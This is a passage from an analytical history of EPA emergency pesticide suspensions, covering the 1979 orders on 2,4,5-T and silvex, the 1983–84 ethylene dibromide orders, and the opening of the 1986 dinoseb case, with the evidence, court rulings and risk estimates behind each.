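The animal evidence was much stronger. In one of the two main studies EPA relied on, TCDD had toxic effects on the fetuses of monkeys that received 0.002 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day. In the other, by Dow, rats received half that dose, the lowest in the experiment, and in some generations significantly more pups were born dead or died within three weeks. Nobody had found a dose low enough to have no effect. The companies that later challenged the orders conceded that TCDD was extremely toxic to the fetuses of certain animals.

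This made TCDD a plausible cause of miscarriages, but only if the women had taken in enough of it. For a woman weighing 60 kilograms, the rats' dose would be 0.06 micrograms a day. Walstad and Dost estimated that an ordinary forest application left no more than about 20 micrograms of TCDD on a hectare. To reach the rats' dose, she would have had to take in all the TCDD that fell on 30 square metres every day.

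That calculation relies on two favourable assumptions. The first is that the product contains only 0.01 parts per million of TCDD. At the 0.1 parts per million that Dow was achieving around 1970, the area would be 3 square metres. The second is that people are no more sensitive than rats. EPA had worried about this since the early 1970s, because thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, had been 60 times as dangerous to humans as to mice. Still, even the less favourable figures require a large daily intake of a chemical that foresters applied to any one plot only two or three times in several decades.

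EPA acknowledged in its order that it had no measurements of what the Alsea women had taken in. In a passage that Wendy Wagner quotes, the agency decided, given the correlation and the animal data, that it was "reasonable and in the public interest to assume" that the women had been exposed. This reasoning was partly circular, because EPA used the miscarriages as evidence of the exposure it then blamed for them.

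### The orders of 28 February 1979

The Colorado State researchers delivered their final report in late January or early February 1979. EPA reviewed it and issued both emergency orders on 28 February, just before the March spraying. The agency said it skipped a hearing because there was not enough time to complete one before the season.

| Use | 2,4,5-T | Silvex |
|---|---|---|
| Forestry, rights-of-way, pasture | Stopped | Stopped |
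| Home and garden, aquatic weeds and ditch banks | Already restricted from 1970 | Stopped |
| Commercial and ornamental turf | Not named in the order | Stopped |
| Rice, rangeland, sugar cane, orchards and some non-crop uses | Any registered use continued | Any registered use continued |

The three uses of 2,4,5-T that EPA suspended accounted for nearly 7 million of the 9.3 million pounds Americans used each year, or about 74 per cent.

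Walstad and Dost found it paradoxical that rice growers and ranchers could keep using the herbicides. Timing may explain the exception for rice. Growers mostly sprayed in late June or early July, so a hearing of three and a half to four months could have been over or nearly over by then. EPA could therefore have used an ordinary suspension for rice if it had thought the use an imminent hazard, but it did not start one. Lower exposure is an unlikely explanation, because Hatch and Kline estimated that 50 to 60 per cent of people in rice-farming areas were likely to be exposed in any year, compared with a small proportion in the forests. It is harder to explain why EPA treated pasture and rangeland differently, unless it was relying on the fact that few people live on rangeland.

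EPA expected the suspension process to take three and a half months and considered the benefits of the suspended uses over that period nominal. Users had other herbicides, but Dow argued that no alternative, chemical or otherwise, gave the same public benefits, as New Zealand's Press reported in *Hearings begin on 2,4,5-T ban* (1979).

The three and a half months included the whole spring spraying season, and foresters who missed it might have had to wait until the next year. But a plot needs spraying only two or three times in the life of its trees, so a year's delay was probably tolerable, even if the alder grew in the meantime.

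### The objections in court

Dow and 20 other plaintiffs attacked Alsea II from almost every side. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan answered them as follows:

| Objection | Judge Harvey's answer |
|---|---|
| Hospital records miss women whom doctors treated in offices and clinics, and doctors in the study area may have sent more women to hospital | It was reasonable to assume equal hospitalisation rates, and the plaintiffs had opinions but no figures to the contrary |
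| The researchers had emergency-room data from one hospital but not all, and some hospitals withheld information | This cast doubt on the study, but the objection was speculative |
| Many women from the control area went to hospitals in Idaho, which the study left out, and recorded diagnoses were unreliable | The same |
| A simpler statistical test showed no significant link, and one unusual month, June 1976, could explain any link there was | This was a serious criticism, but there was testimony that the data still suggested a link |
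| The study area may have had more women of childbearing age and more temporary residents in summer | The same |
| The three-year analyses used estimated numbers of births | The same |
| Miscarriages did not clearly increase after a 1976 accident released large amounts of TCDD at Seveso, Italy | The evidence was second-hand and incomplete |
| Women near Alsea could not have taken in enough TCDD to harm a pregnancy | Nobody had established a safe dose, and exposure was possible through water, food and skin |

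These objections bear on different findings. If doctors near Alsea sent more women to hospital, or if women from the control area went to Idaho, the index would be higher in the study area even if spraying had no effect. Neither explains a peak in June. Temporary residents might explain it, because a summer visitor could miscarry locally but give birth elsewhere, adding to the ratio's numerator but not its denominator. A single unusual month might also explain it. Each of the three conclusions had a possible explanation other than spraying, but the plaintiffs had to combine several explanations to account for all three.

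The data from Seveso were potentially their best evidence, since an EPA expert conceded that if Alsea II was right, miscarriages at Seveso should have risen significantly. Harvey gave the data little weight because he had only incomplete reports, and EPA's witnesses had described problems with how the Italian researchers collected them.

Dow also complained that EPA had neither answered criticism of Alsea II from its own employees and contractors nor consulted some of the officials running the 1978 review. Harvey dismissed the complaint in a footnote, partly because nobody testified about it at the hearing. It deserved more attention, because a regulator about to act without hearing the other side has all the more reason to answer its internal critics first.

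### Stopping silvex by analogy

Nobody had studied whether silvex was linked to miscarriages in people. EPA suspended it because it was chemically similar to 2,4,5-T, it also contained TCDD, and foresters would probably switch to it if they lost 2,4,5-T.

If TCDD was causing miscarriages, it would make little sense to ban one source and let people replace it with another. The argument that people would switch to silvex was strong for forests, pastures and rights-of-way. It was much weaker for gardens and ditch banks, where the government had restricted 2,4,5-T since 1970 and the new order gave people no new reason to switch. For those uses, EPA had to rely on the animal studies and on an analogy with Alsea II, a doubtful study of a different chemical in a different setting.

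Harvey heard very little about this because the plaintiffs concentrated on 2,4,5-T. He found "minimal evidence" in favour of suspending silvex but let that order stand too. Dow's choice of focus may have affected the silvex ruling as much as the strength of EPA's case did.

### Why the judge upheld orders he would not have issued

Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, Harvey had to decide whether EPA had considered the relevant factors and whether it had made a clear error of judgment. He found that EPA had considered the factors in his five-part test for an emergency, which left only the question of clear error.

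Drawing on earlier cases, Harvey wrote that the plaintiffs apparently had to show a "complete lack of foundation" for EPA's conclusions, and that suggestive but inconclusive studies could be enough for the agency. Alsea II was suggestive, and the animal studies gave the suspicion some biological support. Harvey could therefore think the evidence too weak for an emergency ban and still find that EPA's conclusions had some foundation.

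The shortage of time also helped EPA more than its opponents. Harvey accepted hospital records partly because a more thorough study would have missed the March deadline. The plaintiffs had sued only a month before the hearing and could not easily have surveyed doctors across Oregon by then, yet he rejected several objections because they had no hard data. One defense is that FIFRA makes registrants prove their products are safe, and Dow had been selling this one for decades. But it means a hurried study can survive in court largely because nobody has had time to do a better one.

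### How Alsea II held up

The EPA's Alsea II study held up badly under review. Wagner, Witt and colleagues at Oregon State University concluded in *A Scientific Critique of the EPA Alsea II Study and Report* (1979) that if spraying and miscarriages were related, the relationship was not apparent and "cannot be tested using the data from the Alsea II study".

Walstad and Dost listed 14 publications that they said had refuted the study, including reviews by government bodies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. That total overstates the number of independent assessments. Two came from the same Oregon State group, and another was by Nathan Mantel, a statistician who had given an affidavit for Dow's side in court. A research programme on managing forest vegetation also helped pay to publish Walstad and Dost's review.

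The assessment by Columbia University researchers Hatch and Kline carries more weight because EPA paid for it. They wrote that the conclusions of Alsea II "may have been unwarranted" and blamed the considerable time pressure on its researchers. Most people in that part of Oregon went to private doctors, so hospital records would miss many miscarriages. Nobody had checked whether the women were at home during the spraying. Hatch and Kline thought the results at best suggested a relationship that studies of individual women would have to confirm.

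They then tried to design such a study and found that the Oregon coast had too few people. Women in its forested areas had about 1,400 live births a year. In five years of doctors' records, they expected to find about 600 miscarriages with usable data. If foresters treated 4 per cent of the land each year and the herbicide acted only during one three-month stage of pregnancy, comparing those miscarriages with 600 other pregnancies could reliably detect an effect only if the herbicide roughly quadrupled the odds of miscarriage. Heavy smoking raises the odds by a factor of 1.7, and even this better study would probably have missed an effect of that size.

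Their figures also make it hard to believe that Alsea II had detected a real effect of moderate size. If 4 per cent of pregnant women lived close enough to the spraying to be exposed, and exposure doubled their risk of miscarriage from 15 to 30 per cent, the rate for the whole area would rise only from 15 to 15.6 per cent. To produce an outstanding peak, spraying would have had to be extremely harmful or reach far more people than those near the treated land. Such wide exposure is conceivable, because the valleys could funnel drifting spray and the streams could carry it.

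Later measurements provided little evidence of widespread exposure. EPA tested the milk of 105 nursing mothers in California, Oregon and Washington for TCDD and found none, using a method with a detection limit of 1 to 4 parts per trillion. Further research at Seveso also provided evidence against a large effect on miscarriage. Walstad and Dost estimated that average TCDD levels on the ground in two zones near the Seveso factory were 1,500 and 25,000 times what a forest application would leave, and reported no discernible increase in miscarriages. The evidence on birth defects there was still unclear.

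None of this proved 2,4,5-T safe. Two studies in Australia and New Zealand found correlations between its use and certain birth defects, though they had some of the same limits as Alsea II. Alsea II failed as evidence that spraying had caused miscarriages, but there was still no good study of the risk to people who lived near the forests.

### The disputed samples

After critics pointed out that Alsea II had no evidence of exposure, EPA went back to Oregon in 1979 to collect tissue and environmental samples. It told the people affected to expect results within months, but years later they were still trying to get the results through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

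Wendy Wagner describes a leaked table that appeared to show abnormally high dioxin levels in tissue from a child with a brain disorder and from a deformed cat, both born in the Alsea region during the spring spraying season. She also reports an allegation that EPA had promised Dow it would keep the results secret if Dow stopped defending 2,4,5-T. Her source was Michael Axline, the lawyer for the people suing EPA.

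Walstad and Dost offer a more mundane explanation for at least some high readings. They write that a laboratory, to save time, had analysed a few sludge samples from a factory site in Michigan together with the Oregon samples, and that its report did not fully identify which was which. A check of the codes traced all the highly contaminated samples to Michigan. But their account concerns sediment, while the leaked table concerned tissue, so it may not explain the readings in the table.

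EPA had none of these results when it issued the orders, and they cannot justify the suspension in retrospect. If high dioxin levels in local tissue had been confirmed, they would have helped fill the gap in Alsea II, but a few samples could not have shown that spraying caused the miscarriages.

### A temporary ban that lasted almost six years

The registrants asked for a suspension hearing, which began in the spring of 1979, but they soon withdrew. The emergency orders then stayed in force under FIFRA. The registrants' reasons for withdrawing are unclear, but they may have preferred to save their evidence for the cancellation case, since the spring spraying season was already passing.

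EPA also moved towards cancelling the remaining uses. Its Scientific Advisory Panel of outside scientists reviewed the data on those uses and found "no evidence of an immediate or substantial hazard". The panel thought the evidence was too uncertain for a cancellation hearing, but EPA wanted a hearing because of that uncertainty. EPA based its December 1979 decision on animal tests and estimates of exposure, and did not mention Alsea II in the supporting documents. Alsea II was a study of forest spraying and had limited bearing on rice and rangeland, though its omission might look like a quiet retreat.

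GAO also agreed to review whether EPA's suspension procedures were appropriate and whether Congress should amend the law to make them fairer, according to its 1980 report, *EPA Procedures in Suspending Uses of Pesticides*.

The cancellation hearing on all uses of both herbicides opened in March 1980. It lasted a year, with more than 100 witnesses, 1,500 exhibits and 23,000 pages of transcript. The parties then stopped to negotiate. After more than two years of talks, Dow withdrew on 14 October 1983, having spent about $10 million on its defence. It maintained that both products were safe. According to Wendy Wagner, Dow had concluded that the cost was unreasonable for a product with a small market and ready substitutes, and that EPA was ignoring the science. She also points to lawsuits by Vietnam veterans over Agent Orange, in which an official finding against 2,4,5-T could have been very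 expensive for the company.

On the same day, EPA issued a notice to cancel all remaining uses. Union Carbide and a coalition of 14 other companies and trade groups contested it, but an administrative law judge dismissed their challenge in January 1985, and the cancellations became final on 11 February. Until that November, Union Carbide could sell its remaining stocks for the uses that EPA had not suspended. The dispute therefore ended without a ruling on whether 2,4,5-T had caused miscarriages.

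### Whether EPA had enough evidence at the time

The later failure of Alsea II does not settle whether the emergency orders were reasonable in February 1979. EPA knew then that the herbicides contained a highly toxic contaminant with no known safe dose, that the study had found a correlation in people, and that the spraying season was about to begin. But ten reviewers were sceptical, EPA had no measurements of exposure, and the researchers had warned against reading too much into their results.

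A rough calculation suggests that the forest ban was defensible even if Alsea II was probably wrong. By Hatch and Kline's figures, women in Oregon's coastal forests had about 1,650 recognised pregnancies a year. If 4 per cent of these women were exposed and the herbicide doubled their risk, it would cause about ten extra miscarriages a year. Even with only a one-in-ten chance that the effect was real, a ban would prevent an average of one miscarriage a year. It would also delay spraying on a small fraction of the forest by a season. Many people would accept that delay, though they might reasonably object if the chance of a real effect were one in a hundred.

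This reasoning justifies a precaution, but EPA overstated the evidence. Its order called the relationship between spraying and miscarriages "striking" and the study a "dramatic and troubling new point of departure". EPA should have called the study weak evidence of a serious danger and explained why weak evidence was enough when a short ban would do little harm. Some newspapers went further and wrote as if EPA had discovered that the herbicide caused the miscarriages.

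The case for a low standard of evidence also depended on the ban being short. EPA weighed the benefits of only three and a half months of use, but the orders lasted almost six years. The registrants share the blame, since they abandoned the hearing that could have tested the evidence early. But EPA could have revisited the orders once its own consultants doubted the study, when it no longer had the excuse that the spraying season was only days away.

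The evidence also fit some of the suspended uses much better than others. Alsea II was about forests, and Hatch and Kline thought nobody could infer anything from it about the risks of other uses. An emergency ban on spraying 2,4,5-T in forests was a reasonable gamble, and banning silvex there too prevented its use as an obvious substitute. For pastures and rights-of-way, EPA had the animal studies but no comparable human evidence. The case was weakest for silvex in gardens and on ornamental turf, where EPA had no study of miscarriages and the March forest-spraying season created no deadline.

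## Which uses of ethylene dibromide were stopped at once, and which were not

EPA next used its emergency power in 1983, against ethylene dibromide (EDB), a liquid whose vapour kills insects and worms. It distinguished between uses much more carefully than it had with 2,4,5-T and silvex. It stopped one use at once, allowed a year for another to end, started ordinary cancellation for several more and let a few continue. Four months later it decided that two of the uses in ordinary cancellation were also emergencies.

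American companies made over 300 million pounds of EDB a year. Most of it went into leaded petrol to stop lead building up in engines, a use FIFRA does not cover. Over 20 million pounds went into pesticides. Growers injected it into fields before planting to kill nematodes, microscopic worms that attack roots. Others poured it into stored grain, applied it inside milling machinery or used it to kill fruit flies in citrus.

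### When soil fumigation looked like the safe use

In 1975 the National Cancer Institute warned that EDB appeared to cause cancer in laboratory animals, and EPA opened a formal review in December 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *Ethylene Dibromide (EDB)* (1985), a collection of press articles for members of Congress, includes a *Science* magazine report that the review should have taken 43 weeks. Industry objected at every step, and EPA took three years to reach a proposal.

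That proposal, of 10 December 1980, was almost the reverse of what EPA eventually did. It would have cancelled EDB for stored grain, milling machinery and felled logs and phased it out for fruit, but let growers keep injecting it into the soil. EPA (1983) later explained in a press release that soil fumigation "did not appear to result in significant human exposure".

This was a reasonable guess in 1980. Studies from 1978 had found EDB in flour and baked goods, according to Aidala's regulatory history for Congress, *Ethylene Dibromide* (1984), so people were plainly eating it. Nobody had shown that they were getting it from treated fields. But EPA seems to have had little data on groundwater either way, and it was about to let soil fumigation, by far the largest use, continue. That use had also just grown, because growers had switched to EDB after EPA acted in 1979 against DBCP, a similar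 soil fumigant that had made male factory workers sterile.

EDB was found in groundwater in Georgia in March 1982, and later in Florida, California and Hawaii (Simpson 1984, *Ethylene Dibromide*). Florida detected it in 500 wells across 12 counties, including one with 300 to 600 parts per billion (ppb). EPA estimated that drinking water with 1 ppb for a lifetime would cause 1.5 extra cancers per 1,000 people. Regulators had acted on other chemicals at much lower risks, around one in 100,000 or one in a million. *Science* suggested that part of the blame in Florida lay with a Department of Agriculture handbook, which told farmers to apply EDB more often and at higher concentrations than EPA recommended.

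EPA still took eighteen months to act on soil fumigation after the Georgia finding. According to the articles that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, John Todhunter, the head of EPA's pesticides office, demanded numerous revisions of the EDB report and cut the staff who handled such reviews from 128 to about 20. Florida imposed its own ban on soil fumigation with EDB in July 1983. EPA's delay before declaring an emergency was several times as long as the three or four months that a suspension hearing would have taken.

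### The decision of 30 September 1983

EPA's decision covered 122 registered products. The usage estimates below are Simpson's and come from different years, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Use | Pounds a year | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Soil fumigation | About 18 million (until 1981) | Emergency suspension |
| Milling machinery | 465,000 (1977) | Cancellation after 30 days unless someone asked for a hearing |
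| Stored grain | 57,500 (1982) | The same |
| Felled logs | Small | The same |
| Quarantine treatment of fruit and vegetables | 83,500 (1977) | Phase-out by 1 September 1984 |
| Beehives, clothing and furniture in vaults, Japanese beetle control | Small | Allowed to continue, with new labels and more data |

EPA estimated that soil fumigation made up over 90 per cent of EDB's use as a pesticide, and these figures suggest about 97 per cent. Banning it therefore ended nearly all pesticide use of EDB but barely reduced the amount getting into food.

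EPA valued soil fumigation at $40 million a year and the treatment of harvested fruit at $29 million. Based on the quantities in the table, that is about $2 per pound of EDB used on soil and $350 per pound used on fruit. Most of the fruit benefit came from grapefruit that Florida sold to Japan, which insisted on treatment against fruit flies. A Japanese official told *Science* that Japan had accepted cold storage instead "for a long time". But *EDB and the Agriculture Community* (Zinn 1984) reports that Department of Agriculture staff did not expect an acceptable alternative until the autumn of 1984. If they were correct, a phase-out ending that September was about right.

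Fruit also posed less risk to consumers. Packers fumigated only about 2 per cent of the citrus that Americans ate, and EPA put the average consumer's lifetime cancer risk from it at one in 100,000. Workers who handled the fruit were in much more danger. EPA had calculated in an internal study that, in theory, 999 of every 1,000 workers exposed at the legal maximum could get cancer. It responded with interim rules on respirators, protective clothing and ventilation. Unions wanted more, and petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for an emergency limit on workplace exposure, but that agency refused, saying it had no documented evidence of an emergency.

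EPA's best reason for treating soil differently from grain was probably that contaminated groundwater is hard to clean. Grain loses EDB when heated, aired or left standing, but there was no comparably easy way to remove the chemical from an aquifer. EDB that a grower injected during a four-month hearing might not reach a well until long afterwards, so EPA had to treat the release of the chemical as the harm to prevent. That stretches the emergency test, which concerns serious harm during the hearing, but it is sensible if nobody can recover the chemical later.

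However, the order did not fully follow this logic. It stopped sale and distribution, but according to Zinn, growers could still use the stocks they had. Each pound they injected would threaten groundwater as much as a newly bought pound. If many growers already had enough for their next planting, the order prevented little contamination during the months that were supposed to justify emergency action.

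EPA's decision on grain is harder to defend on the agency's own figures. In September 1983 it estimated that EDB in an ordinary diet could cause up to three extra cancers per 1,000 people over a lifetime, and it considered treated grain the main known source. It attributed the same risk to a lifetime of drinking water with 2 ppb of EDB. Everyone who ate bread and cake faced the dietary risk, whereas only people with contaminated wells faced the risk from water. EPA nevertheless let grain fumigation continue during any cancellation hearing, which it expected to take one to two years. It said it would consider an emergency suspension if tests under way on flour, baked goods, milk and meat made the hazard clearer.

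### Muffin mix and the second order

Florida started its own food tests in September 1983. On 20 December it stopped the sale of grain products with more than 1 ppb of EDB, the lowest level its laboratories could detect. The ban covered 76 products, including some sold as Betty Crocker, Aunt Jemima and Pillsbury. They typically contained 15 to 20 ppb, although one sample had 755. In early January, federal spot checks found residues elsewhere, and Procter & Gamble withdrew muffin mixes in California that contained up to 2,200 ppb.

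EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus announced the second emergency order on 3 February 1984. It suspended EDB for stored grain and milling machinery, banning use as well as sale. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, he said that EPA had received data four days earlier showing higher levels than it had expected.

The states had no federal limit to apply to the food already in shops. In 1956 the Food and Drug Administration had exempted EDB on grain from residue limits, because it believed that the chemical disappeared during processing. EPA now recommended three limits, which fell at each stage because milling and baking drive off much of the EDB:

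| Food | Recommended limit | Share of tested food above it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grain | 900 ppb | About 2% |
| Flour, cake mixes and other food that needs cooking | 150 ppb | About 1% of wheat mixes, 7% of corn mixes |
| Bread, biscuits and other ready-to-eat food | 30 ppb | 1 to 2% |

Nearly everything on the shelves could therefore stay there. The suspension stopped people from treating more grain, and EPA expected existing residues to take three to five years to leave the food supply.

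The limits were advisory until 23 April 1984, and states could set stricter ones even after that. Massachusetts allowed 1 ppb in any food. New York allowed 10 ppb in ready-to-eat food, 50 in mixes and 300 in raw grain. Companies could legally move products to states with looser rules, and Quaker Oats confirmed that it had redistributed a pancake batter and a coffee cake mix that failed the Massachusetts test. Strict rules in some states may therefore have left some consumers elsewhere with more EDB in their food.

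Ruckelshaus did not suspend fruit fumigation. On 2 March he set an interim limit for citrus and papaya of 250 ppb in the whole fruit, which EPA considered equivalent to 30 ppb in the part people eat, and he kept the September deadline. He said packers had already essentially stopped using EDB on citrus in the United States. California had barred treated fruit from entering the state in January, and Florida was replacing EDB with methyl bromide for domestic shipments.

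Senator David Durenberger complained that a level unsafe in a breakfast muffin was also unsafe in a glass of orange juice. Packers did not fumigate fruit meant for juice, so the example was a poor one, but his argument was stronger for fresh fruit. Grapefruit and oranges that EPA bought in southern supermarkets had averaged about 50 ppb in the edible part, well above the limit for bread.

### A ban that may have waited a month

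Accounts of the second order differ on when it took effect. Zinn gives 3 March in one place and 4 March in another. The February edition of Simpson's *Ethylene Dibromide* (1984) says the order would take effect one month after the announcement. The biologist William Havender, in *EDB and the Marigold Option*, writes that the ban took effect the day Ruckelshaus announced it.

None of them explains the month between the two dates. EPA may have wanted to give mills and grain stores time to change methods, or the March date may come from the cancellation process, in which a notice normally takes effect after 30 days. An emergency suspension normally takes effect immediately, which supports Havender's date, but two separate writers for Congress gave the March date.

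A month's delay would matter, because EPA skipped the hearing on the grounds that there was no time for one. If EPA had started an ordinary suspension of the grain uses on 30 September 1983, it would have had a final order by 29 November at the pace of the 1974 aldrin and dieldrin case, or by 25 February 1984 at the slower pace of the heptachlor and chlordane case. If the March date is right, an ordinary suspension would have stopped grain fumigation sooner than the emergency order did, and the registrants would have had their hearing first.

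EDB's producers might not have wanted a hearing. As of late March 1984, Aidala reports, nobody had appealed against the suspension of any use. Producers sold most of their EDB for petrol and had little reason to pay for a long dispute over the rest, and FIFRA provided for payments to owners of suspended stock. Growers had more reason to object, but a suspension hearing is held only if a registrant asks for one.

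The cancellations met more resistance. Science reported that farm groups, chemical companies and the Department of Agriculture had appealed, which could have kept some uses going until 1986. Aidala mentions only an appeal by the state of Colorado over felled logs, so the other groups may have dropped theirs once EPA suspended the grain uses.

### What EPA knew about food, and when

Critics thought EPA should have stopped grain fumigation years earlier. Witnesses told a House committee in March 1984 that there had been some knowledge of EDB in food as early as 1965. EPA's 1980 report discussed the residues and estimated a lifetime cancer risk of three in 10,000 from an average diet, 300 times the one-in-a-million risk at which the agency had often acted.

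The most damaging evidence came from flour that EPA got from a Department of Agriculture laboratory, which had it from federal food programmes that included school lunches. By 1981, according to Science, analysts had measured up to 4,200 ppb in the flour and an average of about 37 ppb in biscuits baked from it, which was above the 30 ppb limit that EPA recommended three years later. There were only 22 samples, and they may not have been typical of what shops sold, but they were a good reason to test more food quickly. Instead, Florida did much of the testing that forced a decision.

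In September 1983, EPA said it did not yet know the extent of the hazard, and in February 1984 Ruckelshaus pointed to the new data. He also insisted that the limits were strict enough to be "fully protective of public health" while the contaminated grain moved through the food supply. Richard Johnson, who led EPA's work on EDB, had wanted the grain and citrus uses to end the previous summer. But he told Science, "We are not dealing with a crisis," and added that after seven years, another year would not make much difference. Science published his comments on 3 February, the day Ruckelshaus declared the emergency.

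Johnson's remark and the promise of full protection make the second order look less urgent. If people could safely eat the existing residues for three years, it is not obvious why a few more months of fumigation under the same limits would do serious harm. Havender argued that EPA should have kept the limits and dropped the ban.

But in February EPA could not rely on the limits alone. They were not yet binding, several states were not testing any food, and the Food and Drug Administration planned to concentrate on raw grain at first. These problems justified stopping the fumigation during a long cancellation case. They do less to explain why EPA had to stop it before a hearing, especially since it could have started one in September.

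### Whether the risk in food was large enough

Nobody in the dispute denied that EDB caused cancer in rats and mice. David Rall, who directed the government's toxicology programme, said it had done so at the lowest dose in each of three major studies. Cancer specialists disagreed about the risk to people who ate food containing it. Samuel Epstein of the University of Illinois estimated 3,000 cancer deaths a year in a "realistic worst case". Bruce Ames, a biochemist at Berkeley, called it a minor risk in food and compared it with peanut butter, which contains aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen.

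Havender set out the sceptics' case in the most detail. By EPA's estimate, the average person took in 5 to 10 micrograms of EDB a day, which he calculated was less than a quarter-millionth of the rats' dose for their weight. EPA had assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose over that whole range. To check this, he turned to workers who had made EDB and taken in thousands of times more than consumers did. An earlier version of EPA's model predicted ten times as many cancers among them as researchers found, so he divided the estimate for food by ten, to 0.3 per 1,000. He then worked out the risk from three more months of eating the residues:

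0.3 per 1,000 ÷ (70 years × 4 quarters) ≈ 1 in a million

The worker studies are weak evidence. Havender acknowledged that they were small, and Simpson concluded that the few studies of exposed people lacked the statistical power to assess the cancer risk. Some workers also may not have been followed long enough for cancers to appear. Without Havender's correction, EPA's figure gives a three-month risk of about one in 90,000.

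Either risk is tiny for one person, but about 235 million people lived in the United States, so three months of exposure would eventually cause about 250 cancers by Havender's figure and 2,500 by EPA's. A regulator could reasonably call either total serious harm.

Both totals are probably too high, because people seem to have been eating less EDB than EPA had assumed. On 8 February 1984 an EPA official told Senate staff that grain products in a typical diet contained about 3 ppb. At that concentration, someone would have to eat 1.7 kilograms of grain products a day to get even 5 micrograms of EDB. Someone who ate 300 grams a day would face less than a fifth of the risk estimated earlier. Even at that lower risk, there could be as many as 50 cancers by Havender's calculation and 500 by EPA's.

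The ban could prevent only part of that. Most millers had already stopped using EDB by the end of September 1983 because of the bad publicity. People would go on eating grain treated before the order, so the ban's benefit would come gradually. The case for stopping grain fumigation was still good if other methods were safer.

### Exchanging one fumigant for another

Havender's strongest objection was that EPA did not know whether the substitutes for ethylene dibromide (EDB) were safer. Grain companies could turn to phosphine or methyl bromide, but both were more poisonous to workers than EDB. Phosphine was also highly flammable, a hazard in buildings full of explosive grain dust. Because both are gases, a miller could not treat one machine at a time and had to fumigate the whole mill every month to keep insects under control.

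Nobody had tested phosphine for cancer. Tests of methyl bromide were still under way when EPA issued the order, and a study published that month reported that methyl bromide caused tumours in rats after only 13 weeks. According to Havender, EPA never mentioned in its 286-page decision document of September 1983 that cancer data on the two chemicals were missing. This was a serious omission because cancer was the main reason for banning EDB.

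Simpson reports that industry analysts expected mills to rely on better cleaning and new equipment instead of another chemical, and newer mills did not need fumigation at all. Stored grain was harder to protect without chemicals. EPA could argue that a more volatile gas might leave less residue in food, but people had once assumed the same about EDB.

Florida officials had hoped to replace EDB in soil with Telone II, a Dow product, but Dow withdrew it for that use after preliminary results showed rare urinary-tract cancers in laboratory animals. The state was soon considering deep ditches to keep nematodes away from healthy trees.

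Ruckelshaus openly worried about exchanging "the devil we know for the one we don't know". EPA had asked the makers of methyl bromide for health studies about four years earlier, but it waited until early March 1984 to ask how much of the chemical remained in food. By then California had found it in Florida citrus at up to four times the level EPA had deemed acceptable for EDB. Edwin Johnson, who ran EPA's pesticide programmes, said he could offer no excuse for the delay.

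When EPA suspended 2,4,5-T, it also suspended silvex, partly so that foresters could not simply switch to it. Canada did something similar with grain on 23 January 1984, when it suspended EDB together with carbon tetrachloride, carbon disulfide, ethylene dichloride and allyl alcohol. EPA would have found it difficult to suspend the two leading substitutes for EDB, because it needed evidence of an imminent hazard from each chemical. Silvex contained the same dioxin as 2,4,5-T, but phosphine had no such link to EDB, and as long as nobody had tested it for cancer, EPA had no cancer finding on which to suspend it.

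## Weighing farmers' losses in the 1986 dinoseb suspension

EPA had banned EDB without knowing much about the fumigants that would replace it. In October 1986 it again acted on limited information when it suspended dinoseb, a weedkiller that American farmers had used for nearly forty years. This time growers sued and won, without having to show that dinoseb was safe. The courts found that EPA had acted before it knew what the suspension would cost growers of peas, beans, cucumbers and berries in the Pacific Northwest, even though it had time to find out.

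### Birth defects, sperm damage and poisonings

The new evidence was mainly about birth defects. In its emergency order, EPA (1986) relied most on a study of pregnant rabbits, but it also drew on studies of rats and mice:

| Animals | Dose | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant rabbits | 0, 1, 3 or 10 mg per kg of body weight a day by stomach tube, on days 6 to 18 of pregnancy | At 10 mg, defects in 11 of 16 litters, including the brain, spine and skeleton; no sign of harm to the mothers |
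| Pregnant rats | The same doses, on days 6 to 15 | At 10 mg, slightly lighter fetuses, slower bone formation and extra ribs; the mothers also weighed less |
| Rats | Up to 300 parts per million in feed for 11 weeks, then 16 weeks to recover | Lower sperm counts, malformed sperm and poorer reproduction |
| Mice | 0, 1, 3 or 10 mg per kg a day in feed for 100 weeks | Damage to the testes at every dose above zero |

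The rabbit study was alarming because the mothers seemed well, which suggested that a pregnant woman might also absorb a harmful dose without feeling ill. EPA's scientists believed that a single exposure could do irreversible damage before a woman knew she was pregnant.

EPA knew of no studies of birth defects or infertility in people exposed to dinoseb, but it had plenty of evidence of poisoning. A Texas farmworker died in 1983 after a backpack sprayer leaked onto his skin. From 1981 to 1985, California doctors reported 38 cases of general poisoning and 50 eye or skin injuries from dinitrophenols, the chemical family that includes dinoseb. Almost all the dinitrophenol pesticides used in the state contained dinoseb.

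EPA then compared the rabbits' doses with what workers were likely to absorb. It treated 3 mg per kg a day as the highest dose with no effect on the rabbits' young, and divided that by a worker's estimated dose to get the margin of safety. EPA generally wanted this margin to be at least 100. For someone spraying peas in Washington State after the plants had come up, the estimated dose was 1.1 mg per kg and the margin was about 3. For spraying before the plants came up, the estimated dose was 8.8 mg per kg, close to the dose that had deformed the young rabbits. The highest margin EPA calculated for any job on the major crops was 70, for pilots spraying soybeans late in the season.

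These estimates were rough because EPA derived them from measurements of other pesticides and assumed that all the dinoseb on a worker's skin would enter the body. One common form of dinoseb seemed to pass through the skin only about a fifth as well as through the gut. Even if that were true of the product used on peas, a margin of 3 would rise only to about 14. EPA therefore had much better evidence of dangerous exposure than in 1979, when it had assumed that 2,4,5-T had reached the women near Alsea.

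### A ban on every use

On 7 October 1986, EPA Administrator Lee Thomas suspended all of the roughly 300 dinoseb products. He banned use as well as sale, so farmers could not spray what they already had. EPA estimated that 45,000 people applied dinoseb, up to 2,200 of them women. Many others worked in or near treated fields.

Thomas expected a suspension hearing to take four months, during which farmers would normally use only 10 to 15 per cent of a year's dinoseb. He still found an emergency, partly because many of the autumn and winter uses involved hand-held sprayers, which can expose workers heavily. Virtually every dinoseb product was also legal to use on some crop in those months, and he thought a ban on use would be hard to enforce if dealers could keep selling dinoseb.

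EPA also estimated what growers would lose in a year without dinoseb:

| Crop | Estimated annual loss nationwide |
|---|---|
| Peanuts | $71 million |
| Soybeans | $6.2 million |
| Potatoes | $5.7 million |
| Cotton | $2.4 million |
| Green peas | $1.2 million |
| Snap beans | $477,000 |
| Berries | $78,000 |

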